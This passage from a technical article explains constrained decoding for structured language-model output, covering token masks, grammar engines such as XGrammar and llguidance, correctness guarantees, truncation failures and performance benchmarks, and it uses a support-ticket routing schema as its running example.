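| Write JSON with a one-sentence reason | 52.8 | 1.637 s | 2.089 s | 5.50× |
| Choose | none | 0.298 s | 0.345 s | 1.00× |

Writing time grew linearly with length, at 0.275 seconds plus 25.8 ms per token. Choosing an answer took about 0.275 seconds, so the speedup depends almost entirely on how many tokens the program avoids writing. The speedup was 1.3 times at about four tokens and 5.5 times at about fifty. With a sentence of free text, the 95th-percentile time was 0.45 seconds above the mean, compared with at most 0.13 seconds for the other layouts.

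These ratios are for short messages, with about fifty new tokens to read each time. A long email thread would add the same reading time to both methods, so choosing would save the same number of seconds, but the ratio would be smaller.

Writing compact JSON got all three fields right on 23 of the 47 messages, and choosing got them right on 21. One written answer didn't parse, but choosing always produced a valid answer. Both methods were right on 20 messages, only writing was right on three, only choosing was right on one, and neither was right on 23.

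So the difference in accuracy rests on four messages. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen 10 times in 16, so the test can't show that writing is more accurate. The results are consistent with choosing being anywhere from about 12 points less accurate to 4 points more accurate. Repeating the test added no information, because each method gave the same answers in all three passes.

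The gap came from `scope`, where writing got 30 right and choosing got 28. Bartlett thought this might be because the right `scope` depends on the other two fields, but choosing scores each field without taking into account its picks for the others. He tried choosing `tool` and `mode` first and adding them to the text before scoring `scope`, but choosing still got 28 right.

The timing result is much more certain than the accuracy result, at least for this model and card, because the times for the four layouts fit the line to within a few milliseconds. A team would need several hundred labeled tickets of its own to detect a four-point difference in accuracy between the methods.

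## Enforcing a format during generation, step by step

Choosing from a list works for `team`, but the model has to write `refund_amount` one token at a time. Constrained decoding controls this writing without changing the model. After each forward pass, the software running the model rules out any token that would break the format, then chooses the next token from those that remain.

### The masking loop

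Before generation starts, the engine (the software that enforces the format) compiles the schema into a grammar or a similar set of rules. It then repeats five steps for each token:

1. Run the forward pass to get the logits.
2. Find the allowed tokens, meaning those after which some valid answer is still possible.
3. Set the logit of every other token to minus infinity.
4. Apply the softmax to the changed logits and sample a token.
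5. Update the position in the grammar with the characters of that token.

The loop stops when the sampler picks the end token, a special token that marks the answer as finished.

The result of step 2 is the token mask. If $m_i$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the masked probabilities are

$$p'_i = \frac{m_i \, e^{u_i}}{\sum_j m_j \, e^{u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit, as before. A logit of minus infinity has the same effect as $m_i = 0$, because its exponential is zero. The sum now covers only the allowed tokens, so their probabilities grow until they add up to 1 again. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, note that the allowed tokens keep their probabilities relative to each other.

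Suppose the model's probabilities for the first token of the ticket answer are 0.60 for `Sure`, 0.30 for `{"`, 0.06 for `{` and 0.04 for a code fence. The mask removes `Sure` and the code fence. The remaining two probabilities add up to 0.36, and dividing each by that total raises `{"` to 0.83 and `{` to 0.17, so `{"` is still five times as likely as `{`.

A disallowed token's logit has to be set to minus infinity, not zero. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy vocabulary, "that" has a logit of −0.5 and a probability of .08, so changing its logit to 0 would raise its probability to .13. Subtracting a large penalty doesn't guarantee the format either, because the token keeps a small probability, as Arjmandi (2026) points out in *GRID*, an engine for generating database queries.

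### Six steps of the ticket answer

The ticket schema from the first section can become this grammar, with `number` defined as in the JSON standard:

```
answer = '{"team": "' team '", "urgent": ' bool ', "refund_amount": ' number '}'
team   = 'billing' / 'technical' / 'account' / 'sales'
bool   = 'true' / 'false'
```

JSON allows the fields in any order and with any spacing, but this grammar fixes both to keep the example short. The table shows the first six tokens, with ␣ for a space.

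| Step | Text so far | What must come next | Some allowed tokens | Some forbidden tokens | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | `{"team"` | `{` and `{"` | `Sure`, `[` | `{"` |
| 2 | `{"` | `team"` | `t`, `te`, `team` | `urgent`, `category` | `team` |
| 3 | `{"team` | `":` | `"` and `":` | `s`, `_name` | `":` |
| 4 | `{"team":` | a space and a quotation mark | `␣` and `␣"` | `␣true`, `␣[` | `␣"` |
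| 5 | `{"team":␣"` | one of the four labels | `b`, `bill`, `billing`, `tech`, `sales` | `payments`, `Billing` | `billing` |
| 6 | `{"team":␣"billing` | `",␣"urgent"` | `"` and `",` | `_team`, `"}` | `",` |

Of the first six tokens, the model chooses only the one at step 5, because the rest are fixed text. The model might give `payments` the highest probability there, but that label doesn't exist, so the mask rules it out and the model chooses among the labels that do. The ticket goes to the right team if the most probable of these is `billing` and to the wrong team if it is `account`, though both outputs are valid.

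Later in the answer, after `"refund_amount": 49`, the mask allows another digit, a decimal point, the `e` of an exponent or the closing brace. It blocks a quotation mark, so the number can't turn into a string. After the closing brace, the mask allows only the end token, which it blocked at every earlier step.

### Flat patterns and nested ones

The engine must work out what can come next, and for a flat format like the ticket, a finite-state machine is enough. The machine has a fixed set of states, including a starting state and one or more accepting states that mean the text is complete, and a rule for which state each character leads to. It takes one step for each character of the ticket answer. The path splits into four branches at the label and rejoins at the closing quotation mark. Inside a number, each further digit leads back to the same state.

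*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead otherwise. The mask allows a token if its characters, read in order, lead from the current state to a live one.

This method goes back to *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), the paper behind the Outlines library. The paper's example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the mask forbids only `A`. If the model picks `.2`, the number already has its decimal point, so only `42` and `1` are still allowed. If it picks `1`, every token except `A` is still allowed.

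A state depends only on the position in the pattern, not on the length of the text so far. Willard and Louf could therefore list the allowed tokens for every state before generation and look up the right list at each step. At each step, the version of the Guidance library they compared their method with rechecked the whole text against the pattern from the beginning for each of 50,257 tokens.

A finite-state machine can't handle nesting of unlimited depth. Suppose the support desk wants to store an email thread as a message with a list of replies, where each reply is a message with its own list of replies. The engine has to track how many brackets are open and which kind each one is. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, so it runs out of them if the nesting gets deep enough.

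A pushdown automaton solves this by adding a stack, a list where the program adds and removes items only at the top. In Dong and colleagues' engine, each rule of the grammar becomes a small finite-state machine. When one rule refers to another, as when a message contains a reply, the engine puts its return point on the stack and starts the inner rule. When the inner rule is complete, the engine takes the return point off the stack and continues from there.

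*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with sums such as `(1+2)+3`. A closing parenthesis is forbidden after the text `1`, because there is nothing to close, but allowed after `(1`. Both texts end in the middle of a number, and only the stack of open parentheses differs.

When the text so far fits the grammar in more than one way, Dong and colleagues' engine keeps several stacks and allows a token if any stack allows it. With some grammars the number of stacks can grow exponentially, so Li and colleagues moved to an Earley parser for XGrammar-2. An Earley parser keeps a set of partial matches. Each one records a grammar rule, how much of the rule the text has matched, and where in the text the match began. After `49`, for example, one partial match can continue with more digits, another with a decimal point, and a third treats the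 number as finished and can continue with the closing brace. The partial matches whose next element is a character determine the mask.

An Earley parser can handle any context-free grammar, such as JSON's, in which rules apply the same way wherever they occur. According to *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), the parser's running time grows in proportion to the length of the text for some grammars, but with the cube of the length in the worst case.

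The mask can apply to only part of the answer. XGrammar-2 can leave the text unconstrained until the model writes a tag that marks the start of a function call. It then enforces the schema of that function's arguments and returns to free text afterwards. This lets a model reason or talk to the user in its own words and still produce a valid call. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) deals with a harder case, in which part of the grammar becomes available only after the model has written some of the answer.

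### Tokens that cross grammar boundaries

A grammar describes text in symbols such as a label, a comma or a number, but the model's tokens don't match these symbols one to one. The symbol `true` may be one token or two, `tru` and `e`. A single token may also contain several symbols, such as `}]`, which closes an object and a list. The token `",` at step 6 of the ticket closes the label's string and adds the comma before the next field.

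An early solution was to rewrite the grammar in tokens. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) did this for tasks such as extracting facts from text, where the answer had to use names from a list of 2.7 million. But the same text can split into tokens in several ways. The string `[[[` could be one token, two or three, and a grammar written for one split would reject the others. The paper worked around this by putting spaces between the brackets, which it describes as unprincipled.

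Forbidding tokens that don't line up with a symbol would be worse. Arjmandi notes that database table names are never single tokens, so the model could no longer write them.

Current engines instead check each token byte by byte. They use bytes rather than characters because a token can contain only part of an accented letter or an emoji. Starting from the current state, the engine processes the token's bytes one at a time and allows the token if the grammar accepts all of them, however many symbols the token covers.

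Checking every token separately would take too long. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the Qwen models 151,000 and Gemma 3 262,000 (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*). Engines avoid most of the work by storing the vocabulary as a prefix tree (or trie), in which tokens that begin with the same bytes share a branch. If the grammar rejects a byte, the engine can skip every token further along that branch.

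At step 6, the text so far is `{"team": "billing`, and the next byte has to be a quotation mark. The engine skips every branch that starts with another byte, which rules out nearly the whole vocabulary. In the remaining branch, a comma can follow the quotation mark, but a colon or a closing brace can't, so the engine drops all tokens that begin with `":` or `"}`. It then goes back one byte and tries the next branch. *toktrie 1.7.3*, the documentation of a library for such trees, describes an interface with operations for adding a byte and taking bytes back.

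Arjmandi works through a longer example from databases. A user may read only the tables `employees`, `employees_public` and `orders`, and the model has written `select * from emplo`. The mask allows `yees`, which completes a permitted name, and `y`, which is on the way to one. It forbids `yer` and every longer token that begins with `yer`, because no permitted name starts with "employer". A token that finishes the name and also starts the word `where` is harder to check. Whether `where` can follow depends on the rest of the query, so the engine has to look at the parser's stack.

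Few tokens need this treatment. With a JSON grammar and the Llama 3.1 vocabulary, Dong and colleagues counted 1,134 out of 128,000, so an engine can compute and store the mask for the rest in advance. Guidance AI reports that in its llguidance engine the parser takes part in only 0.1–1% of token checks. A simpler component, the lexer, handles the others by grouping characters into symbols.

*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) summarizes how three of the main engines combine these parts. Outlines builds an index of valid next tokens, XGrammar uses a pushdown automaton that reads bytes, and llguidance walks a prefix tree while checking it against an Earley parser.

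### The guarantee and its conditions

Bhat and colleagues state precisely what a correct mask does. Let $L$ be the set of texts that the grammar accepts, and let $w$ be the tokens written so far. The mask allows a token $v$ exactly when

$$\text{there is some continuation } u \text{ with } \text{text}(w\,v\,u) \in L$$

and it allows the end token exactly when $\text{text}(w) \in L$.

Every finished answer therefore fits the grammar. As long as the grammar accepts at least one text, the empty text can grow into a valid answer. Each allowed token leaves a text that can still do so, so the model always has an allowed next token. The model can stop by itself only with the end token, which is allowed only when the text is already valid.

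The mask must also forbid only the tokens that would break the format. A mask that forbids more can still lead to valid answers, but it may block the one the model would have given.

Bhat and colleagues used Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the GreatGramma algorithm from *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) meets this definition. The proof assumes, among other things, that every single character is also a token and that the grammar ignores some kind of whitespace between symbols. It may not cover languages where whitespace has meaning, such as Python and YAML. The program in the proof is also written for clarity rather than speed, so the result doesn't carry over to the fast engines that servers use.

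The grammar should match the schema exactly. A looser grammar lets invalid answers through, while a stricter one, like the ticket grammar with its fixed field order, produces valid answers but gives the model fewer options. Geng and colleagues call an exact match "true coverage" and point out that nobody can test it fully, because a schema usually has infinitely many valid documents. Some schema keywords are also hard to translate into a grammar. *DConstrain* (2026) describes a compiler that failed on 178 schemas because it couldn't prove that the alternatives under `oneOf` were mutually exclusive.

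The rules can also contradict each other. Arjmandi's engine had a list of permitted column names and a general pattern that column names had to match. One real database had a column called `Official_ratings_(millions)`, but the pattern didn't allow parentheses. The model could start writing the name but never finish it, and within 100 test generations the engine reached a point where it allowed no token at all. A JSON schema could cause the same failure if a field's `enum` lists a label that its `pattern` forbids. The engine now checks for such contradictions before generation starts.

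While writing their proof, Bhat and colleagues found a bug in how GreatGramma's published design handles the end token. The design allowed the end token in the machine's starting state so that it could handle empty input. But with a pattern that accepts `a`, `aba`, `ababa` and so on, reading `ab` returns the machine to that state. The model could therefore stop in the middle of a symbol, before the `a` that has to follow. Giving the machine a separate starting state, to which it never returns, fixed the bug.

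Even a perfect mask can't guarantee a valid answer if generation stops at the token limit. The mask ensures that the text so far can be completed into a valid answer, but not that the model will complete it in time. JSON allows any amount of whitespace and any number of digits, so a model can keep writing allowed tokens indefinitely.

In *TruncProof*, Kato and Tarashima (2026) measured the effect of a tight length limit by giving two small models 100 tasks and capping each answer at 1.1 times the length of the reference answer. With Outlines, SynCode and XGrammar enforcing JSON's grammar, only 1% to 36% of the answers parsed, mainly because the models used up tokens on whitespace.

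In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) used a cap of 120 tokens, which they considered more than enough for the same 100 tasks. With four engines, 88% to 96% of outputs parsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, this was about the same as the 93.6% that parsed without enforcement.

The share of schema-valid answers in that test was even lower, at 77% to 90%. Collura and colleagues attribute this to models that keep opening new objects and lists without closing them. They also report that raising the cap to 4,096 tokens barely improved schema validity, even where every answer parsed, so truncation can't explain the remaining failures. If a finished answer breaks its schema, either the engine's grammar was looser than the schema or the engine had a bug.

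Both groups solve the token problem by estimating the fewest tokens needed to complete the answer after each candidate token. Their engines forbid any candidate that would need more tokens than remain in the budget. With this rule, every answer parsed in both studies, and every answer in Collura and colleagues' study also met the schema.

An answer that finishes within the token limit can still be wrong. Suppose the model has written `"refund_amount": 49` and there is room for one more token. A counting mask allows only the closing brace, and the customer gets $49 instead of $49.90. Without the mask, the answer would break off and fail to parse, and the program could ask again with a higher limit. For a field that moves money, the parse error is probably better. In Kato and Tarashima's test, the answers were always valid, but when the models picked the most probable token at each step, they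 matched the reference only 21% of the time for Gemma2-2B and 2% for Llama2-7B. Searching over many possible continuations raised these rates to 58% and 41% but took 11 to 20 times as long.

### Rules that a mask can't enforce

A mask can enforce some links between fields. If only billing tickets may carry a refund, the programmer can write one grammar branch that pairs `billing` with any amount and another that pairs the other labels with `0`. This works because there are only a few cases to write out. It also makes the order of the fields matter. If the label comes first and the model wrongly writes `technical`, the mask forces the refund to 0, so both fields are wrong but consistent with each other.

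Other rules have too many cases. Suppose each ticket has a list of tags, and no tag may appear twice. The grammar has to track which tags have been used so far, and $n$ possible tags give $2^n$ combinations. That is 16 for four tags and about a million for twenty. If the tags are free text, the number of cases has no limit. A stack doesn't help, because the machine can read it only from the top and would have to discard entries to reach the ones below.

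A grammar also can't enforce sums. A record of disputed charges might need a `total` equal to the sum of the separate amounts, but a grammar only describes which characters can follow each other. JSON Schema has no keyword for sums either, so an answer with the wrong total can still be schema-valid.

Some rules depend on text the model hasn't generated yet. Arjmandi shows that no left-to-right mask based on a context-free grammar can enforce permissions on individual database columns. A query names its columns before its tables, so when the model writes `salary`, the engine can't determine which table the column belongs to. Queries can also give tables temporary names, which a context-free grammar can't trace back to the tables.

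The mask also allows a token if any valid continuation exists, however low that continuation's probability. This can lead the model to an answer it would rarely generate without the mask, which changes the probabilities of whole answers.

Programs have to check rules like these after the answer is complete. Arjmandi's engine does this for column permissions. If a query breaks one, the model gets a description of the violation and one chance to repair the query. On Spider, a standard test of turning questions into database queries, this raised the share of executable queries to 94.5% for a model with 7 billion parameters.

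## Keeping the enforcement fast

To enforce a format, the engine has to compile the schema before generating the first token, then work out at every step which of 100,000 or more tokens the grammar allows. If implemented carelessly, either task can take longer than the model's own computation. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, earlier engines needed tens of minutes to prepare common grammars.

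An engine could avoid masks by sampling a token, testing it, and sampling again if it fails. Moskal, Nori and colleagues, who developed the llguidance engine, explain in *LLGuidance* that in the worst case this loop runs through the whole vocabulary, and the next forward pass can't start until the loop ends.

A mask, by contrast, can be ready before the engine needs it. Once the model has chosen a token, the GPU runs the forward pass that reads that token while the CPU works out which tokens may follow. If the CPU finishes before the GPU, the mask adds almost no delay. According to Moskal and colleagues, the CPU has 0.1 to 10 ms to compute the mask, depending on the batch size, the number of CPU cores and the speed of the model.

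### Sorting the vocabulary in advance

XGrammar does most of its token checking at compile time. For each position in the grammar, it sorts the vocabulary into three groups. The engine can always allow tokens that fit the current rule from beginning to end, and always reject tokens that contain a byte that breaks the rule. The rest, called context-dependent tokens, finish the rule and continue past its end, so whether they are valid depends on the stack.

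When the model is writing a JSON string, the token `refund` is always valid, and a token with a raw line break never is, because JSON strings can't contain one. The token `"]` closes the string and then a list, so it is valid only if the string is an item in a list that can end there. XGrammar stores the always-valid and always-invalid tokens for each position in the grammar, so during generation it checks only tokens like `"]` against the stack.

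Dong and colleagues cut the number of context-dependent tokens for the JSON grammar from 1,134 to 120. Their compiler finds every place where the grammar uses a rule and collects what can follow it. If only a comma, a colon or a closing bracket can follow a string, a token that closes the string and continues with a letter is always invalid, so the compiler can reject it in advance.

A mask with one bit per token takes up 16 KB, and a large grammar needs masks for many positions. At most positions the grammar allows nearly all tokens or nearly none, so XGrammar usually stores only the allowed tokens or only the rejected ones, whichever list is shorter. Dong and colleagues measured under 40 microseconds (µs) per token on JSON schemas, less than 0.3% of the 15.4 ms that Llama-3.1-8B took to generate each token in Geng and colleagues' benchmark.

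Preparing the stored lists adds compile time. Moskal and colleagues found that this step often took XGrammar seconds and sometimes minutes. Half of its masks then took under 8 µs, but a mask could take tens or hundreds of milliseconds on schemas that didn't suit the lists.

### Computing masks on the fly

llguidance prepares very little in advance. It walks the prefix tree afresh at every step, so it needs a very fast test for each byte. It gets one from regular-expression derivatives. A regular expression is a compact pattern for text, and its derivative with respect to a character is the pattern that remains after reading that character.

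The pattern for the ticket's `team` field is `billing|technical|account|sales`. Its derivative with respect to `b` is `illing`. Its derivative with respect to `p` matches nothing, so the engine skips `payments` and every other token that starts with `p`. The pattern for a whole number is `[0-9]+`. Reading a digit leaves `[0-9]*`, which also matches the empty string, so the number may end there.

The engine gives each remaining pattern a number and stores the result of each step in a table. When the same pattern and byte come up again, it looks up the result. It fills in the table as it goes, so it starts in about 2 ms. Visiting one node of the tree takes about 13 processor cycles.

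At 3 billion cycles per second, a walk over 128,000 nodes would still take more than half a millisecond. The walk is short when the grammar allows few tokens, but inside free text nearly every branch is valid. llguidance therefore groups the tokens made of ordinary string characters by length: up to 10 characters, 11 to 30, and longer. If the pattern allows any text of up to 10 characters, the engine adds that whole group to the mask without walking its branches. For example, when a model has 15 characters left in a notes field capped at 250, the engine adds the group of short tokens at once and walks the tree to check the longer ones.

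Moskal and colleagues timed about two million masks from MaskBench, a test set of JSON schemas:

| Share of the vocabulary allowed | Share of masks | Share of time | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 44.6% | 20.7% | 28 µs |
| 2% to 85% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 576 µs |
| Over 85%, with the grouping shortcut | 53.8% | 55.0% | 61 µs |
| Over 85%, without it | 0.5% | 13.0% | 1,577 µs |

Computing a mask took about 50 µs on average, and 1.6% of the masks took 24% of the total time. OpenAI had switched to llguidance for its own structured output feature by May 2025.

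### Reading the stack once

Parser Stack Classification, published in August 2026 by a group at Peking University, processes even the context-dependent tokens in advance. The group proved that a finite-state machine can decide whether a given token is valid by reading the parser's stack.

The token `}]` is valid if the innermost open bracket is a brace, the object can end there, and the next bracket out is a square one. A small state machine can check this by reading the stack from the top down. Each parser action reads and changes only the top of the stack, so a small state machine can simulate it, and a chain of these machines can simulate all the actions for a token.

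The compiler builds such a machine for every token and merges them into one. It then computes the complete mask for each state of the merged machine. During generation, the engine runs the merged machine over the stack once and looks up the mask for the state it reaches. The time this takes depends on how deep the nesting is, but not on the size of the vocabulary.

Li and colleagues timed the engines on one CPU thread with Llama 3's vocabulary. GreatGramma is the engine from *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*.

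| Engine | Time per mask, JSON schemas | Time per mask, Java code |
|---|---|---|
| Parser Stack Classification | 2.3 µs | 2.4 µs |
| llguidance | 72.7 µs | 1,352 µs |
| GreatGramma | 8,556 µs | 21,403 µs |
| XGrammar | 26,258 µs | 309,514 µs |

The XGrammar figure for JSON is more than 600 times what its developers reported. Something in the test probably didn't suit XGrammar, perhaps the conversion of grammars from another format. The comparison with llguidance looks more reliable, because 73 µs is close to the figure its developers reported.

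Preparation took 28 seconds and 3 GB of memory per JSON schema with Llama 3's vocabulary, and 53 seconds with Gemma 3's larger vocabulary. It took almost 8 minutes for Java and 78 minutes for SQL.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the schema is reused. The method saves about 70 µs per token compared with llguidance, so recovering 28 seconds takes about 400,000 tokens. That is 10,000 ticket answers of 40 tokens, or one day's work for the support desk. The method saves time only if the GPU would otherwise have to wait for llguidance's masks.

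*Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* instead shrinks the vocabulary the engine has to check. It groups tokens into classes whose members are interchangeable under the grammar. Inside a free-text string, for example, `refund` is valid wherever `turtle` is. With JSON schemas, Llama 3's 128,256 tokens fell into about 255 classes on average, and the engine needs to check only one token from each. Finding the classes took 0.28 seconds per schema, and the masks are the same as if the engine had checked every token.

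The paper added this step to XGrammar-2, which was already fast on JSON schemas but made generation two to nine times slower on complex grammars such as C++. The step made batched generation up to 75 times faster, but it would make little difference to a ticket router.

### Grammars that change with every request

Compiling a grammar saves time when later requests use the same schema. Agents, programs in which a model works through a task by calling software tools, often can't reuse a schema because each request may offer a different set of tools. Li and colleagues (the XGrammar-2 team) simulated this by giving each of 100 requests a random selection from 1,908 tools. The engine could never reuse a complete grammar, but it could reuse 25.2% of the parts with 10 tools per request and 95.6% with 500.

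XGrammar-2 therefore stores its work separately for each part of a grammar. The rule for a true-or-false field like `urgent` is the same in any schema, so the engine needs to prepare it only once. To find such repeats, the engine computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each part and the parts it refers to. Parts with equal hashes can share stored results. If the text that follows a part differs between two grammars, the engine rechecks only the tokens whose status could change.

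XGrammar-2 also compiles on demand. XGrammar sorts the vocabulary for every position before generation starts, while XGrammar-2 sorts it for a position only when the model first reaches that position. An agent with 500 tools that calls only one of them therefore avoids preparing the other 499, but the first visit to each position is slower.

The CPU can do some of this work during prefill, when it has little else to do while the GPU reads the prompt. XGrammar-2 estimates which positions will take longest and prepares a fixed number of them during that time. Preparing ten raised compile time from 14.5 to 20.1 ms and lowered the 99th-percentile time per mask from 48 to 42 µs. The average stayed at about 13 µs, so the setting matters little. Prefill took 0.10 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B in Geng and colleagues' benchmark, which is enough time for 20 ms of compiling but not for a full second.

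A simple implementation of a length limit, such as a million items in a list or 250 characters in a string, needs a separate state for every possible count. XGrammar-2 instead uses one repeated state with a counter, and checks the counter when a token might cross the limit.

Li and colleagues added these methods one at a time and measured the averages on the schemas in JSONSchemaBench:

| Version | Preparation | Time per mask |
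|---|---|---|
| No optimizations | 4,960 ms | 46 µs |
| With compiling on demand | 612 ms | 722 µs |
| With reuse across grammars as well | 535 ms | 334 µs |
| With compressed repetition as well | 5.4 ms | 126 µs |

Compressed repetition reduced preparation time by far the most, mainly because a few schemas with huge limits had dominated the average. Computing a mask took almost three times as long as in the unoptimized version, but the trade is worthwhile for a single request because 126 µs fits easily within the time of a forward pass.

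The grammar can also change within a request, when a tag marks the start of a function call. To spot the tag, XGrammar-2 uses an Aho–Corasick automaton, which searches for many strings at once. It tracks the longest beginning of any tag that matches the end of the text so far. After `<function=re`, the tag could still be `<function=refund>` or `<function=reroute>`, so the automaton keeps both possibilities open. If the next character fits neither, it falls back to a shorter partial match without rereading the text.

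An ordinary grammar could describe the same behavior, but it would have to spell out every way of not writing a tag. For 100 tags, that grammar took 15.5 seconds to compile, compared with 2.0 seconds for the built-in version.

Programmers describe the switching in JSON. The DeepSeek V4 example in Li and colleagues' May 2026 post about the engine allows any text until the model's reasoning ends, then free text again until a marker opens a tool call. From there it enforces the schema of the tool's arguments. The JSON description can also ban the reasoning markers from the final part of the answer.

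On simulated conversations with function calls, XGrammar-2 compiled in about 10 ms, while XGrammar needed more than 1,000 ms. In a full server, XGrammar-2 added no more than 6% to the response time of the unconstrained model and was about seven times faster than XGrammar. These tests used four small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, where CPU delays are most noticeable.

### An outside measurement

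Most of these timings come from the engines' own developers, and the engines do worse in tests by their competitors. The XGrammar-2 team measured llguidance at about 250 µs per token on one tool-calling format and over 1,000 µs on another, roughly 5 to 20 times the average reported by llguidance's developers. The grammars and processors differed, so both teams' figures may be correct.

Chavan compared two engines built by other people on 14 tasks, using five models of up to 4 billion parameters. XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 ms. It slowed generation by 1.6% to 3.7% on four models and sped it up by 8% on the fifth, which Chavan attributes to variation between runs. If single runs vary that much, the variation could also explain the slowdowns on the other four models.

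Outlines took an average of 2.0 to 4.9 seconds to compile a schema, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds at most. It also slowed generation by 9% to 13% on four of the five models. A ticket answer takes about a second to write, so recompiling the schema for each ticket would take longer than writing the answer. A support desk with one fixed schema could compile it once and store the result.

Chavan tested small schemas, so the results don't contradict the much longer compile times that others report for XGrammar. For a schema the size of the ticket's, 4 to 8 ms is probably the more relevant figure.

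### Skipping the text that the grammar fixes

Constrained generation can even be faster than free generation. Once the model has written `{"team": "b`, the grammar allows only `illing", "urgent": ` before the true-or-false value. The server can add all of this text at once and process it in a single forward pass, the same way it reads a prompt.

The server needs about nine passes for the 40-token ticket answer, one for each of the eight or so tokens that carry values and one more to find out whether the number has ended. At 25 ms per pass, the answer takes a little over 0.2 seconds instead of one second.

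Yin, Sheng and Zheng (2024) call this jump-forward decoding in *Fast JSON Decoding for Local LLMs with Compressed Finite State Machine*. Their program finds the stretches of a schema's finite-state machine where each state has only one exit, and merges each stretch into a single step. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut response times by up to half compared with the constrained decoding tools of the time. They also report that it was faster than normal decoding.

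This works only where the grammar allows exactly one continuation. A grammar that permits JSON's optional whitespace determines little beyond the letters of the field names, so the full speedup also requires a fixed layout.

### One text, several token sequences

Skipping creates a problem because the same text can split into tokens in several ways. For example, the ticket answer can open with the token `{` or `{"`. If only one token is valid, the server can insert it without changing the output, but if several are valid, the server has to pick one, and its choice can affect what the model writes later.

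Suppose the model wrote `b` and the server adds `illing`. The text is correct, but in training the model almost always saw `billing` as one token, so the split version may shift its probabilities for the next choice. Yin and colleagues therefore add the missing characters as text and split the whole text into tokens again, a step called retokenization. Here it would replace `b` and `illing` with `billing`. They measured an overhead of about 4%.

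Zhang and Arora, whose method inserts fixed text as drafts for speculative decoding, traced a case where the way text was split into tokens changed the answer. After an opening brace and a line break, the format required four spaces and a quotation mark. Qwen3.5-0.8B gave a single space a logit of 16.88 and the usual three-space token 16.63. The single space was only about 1.3 times as likely, but greedy decoding picked it and continued with short tokens, using about 40% more tokens for the answer. The grammar-based method inserts the usual tokens, so part of its speedup comes from having fewer tokens to write.

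In a check with higher-precision arithmetic, neither the answers with inserted tokens nor the model's own were systematically more probable. Developers who need exactly the same answers as before should still test this feature before switching it on.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* proves that its method of skipping fixed text leaves the output unchanged, and that no exact method can use fewer forward passes without speculation. Its engine handles nested JSON schemas, but serves only one request at a time when doing so. Support for skipping is uneven across larger servers. In vLLM, *backend guidance*, the code that connects the server to llguidance, lists skipping as future work. According to a comment there, adding fixed bytes always works, but adding fixed tokens works only with tokenizers that split text in one standard way.

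### Why large batches strain the CPU

A forward pass serves every request in the batch at once, but each request is at a different point in its own grammar and needs its own mask. With $B$ requests, $c$ CPU cores working on masks and $t_{\text{mask}}$ per mask, the masks stay hidden only if

$$\frac{B \times t_{\text{mask}}}{c} \lesssim t_{\text{step}}$$

where $t_{\text{step}}$ is the time for one forward pass of the whole batch.

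In Li and colleagues' test of XGrammar-2, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, generated 9,475 tokens per second with 128 requests, or about 13.5 ms per step. At 50 µs each, 128 masks would take one core 6.4 ms, which fits within the step. At 250 µs each, they would take 32 ms, and the GPU would be idle for more than half of every step. Larger models take longer per step and so leave the CPU more time, but small models need enforcement most because they break formats more often.

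The XGrammar-2 test shows the effect in tokens per second:

| Model | Engine | 1 request | 16 requests | 128 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | XGrammar | 462 | 1,712 | 3,021 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | XGrammar-2 | 599 | 4,287 | 9,475 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | XGrammar | 83 | 525 | 738 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | XGrammar-2 | 96 | 920 | 1,938 |

For the 8B model, XGrammar-2 was 1.2 times as fast with one request and 2.6 times as fast with 128. Some of that gap comes from compiling, which also runs on the CPU and grows with the number of requests.

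Averages can hide the longest delays, which matter because the whole batch may have to wait for its slowest mask. According to Moskal and colleagues' figures, one llguidance mask in 200 takes about 1.6 ms. If such masks are independent, a batch of 128 has a nearly 50% chance of containing at least one at each step. A 1.6 ms delay is tolerable, but an engine that sometimes needs 100 ms for a mask would hold up the other 127 requests each time.

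Part of the delay comes from the server's own code. A Python server that loops over requests adds a little overhead for each one, so XGrammar-2 accepts a whole batch in one call and runs the loop in C++, which is much faster. With speculative decoding, it also computes the masks for all the drafted tokens while the GPU checks those tokens.

Skipping fixed text helps less in large batches too. With 64 requests at once, Zhang and Arora's method made generation only 1.1 to 1.7 times faster, compared with nearly three times for a single request. The CPU needs the accepted tokens before it can determine what the grammar fixes next, and the accelerator chip sits idle in the meantime. When a quarter to a half of the requests needed structured answers, those requests finished 2.2 to 3.2 times sooner, but the plain-text requests in the same batches took 7% to 42% longer per token because they had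 to wait as well.

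## Checking that the guarantee holds for real schemas and servers

A correct mask guarantees a schema-valid answer if generation finishes. But the mask enforces only the rules the engine supports, and only if the server turns the engine on for that request. A busy server may also stop an answer early. Tests on real schemas and running servers have found all of these failures, some of which produced no error message.

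### Testing engines on schemas that people use

Geng and colleagues built their benchmark from 9,558 schemas that people had written for real software. About 5,800 came from public code on GitHub and 1,707 from a function-calling dataset. Most of the others came from Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, and from a public schema store. The GitHub schemas range from fewer than ten fields to more than 500. The researchers left both extremes out of the tests as too easy or too hard.

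Each open-source engine constrained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, as it wrote one document per schema at temperature 0. A separate validator then checked the document. An engine failed a schema if either compiling the schema or generating the document took more than 40 seconds.

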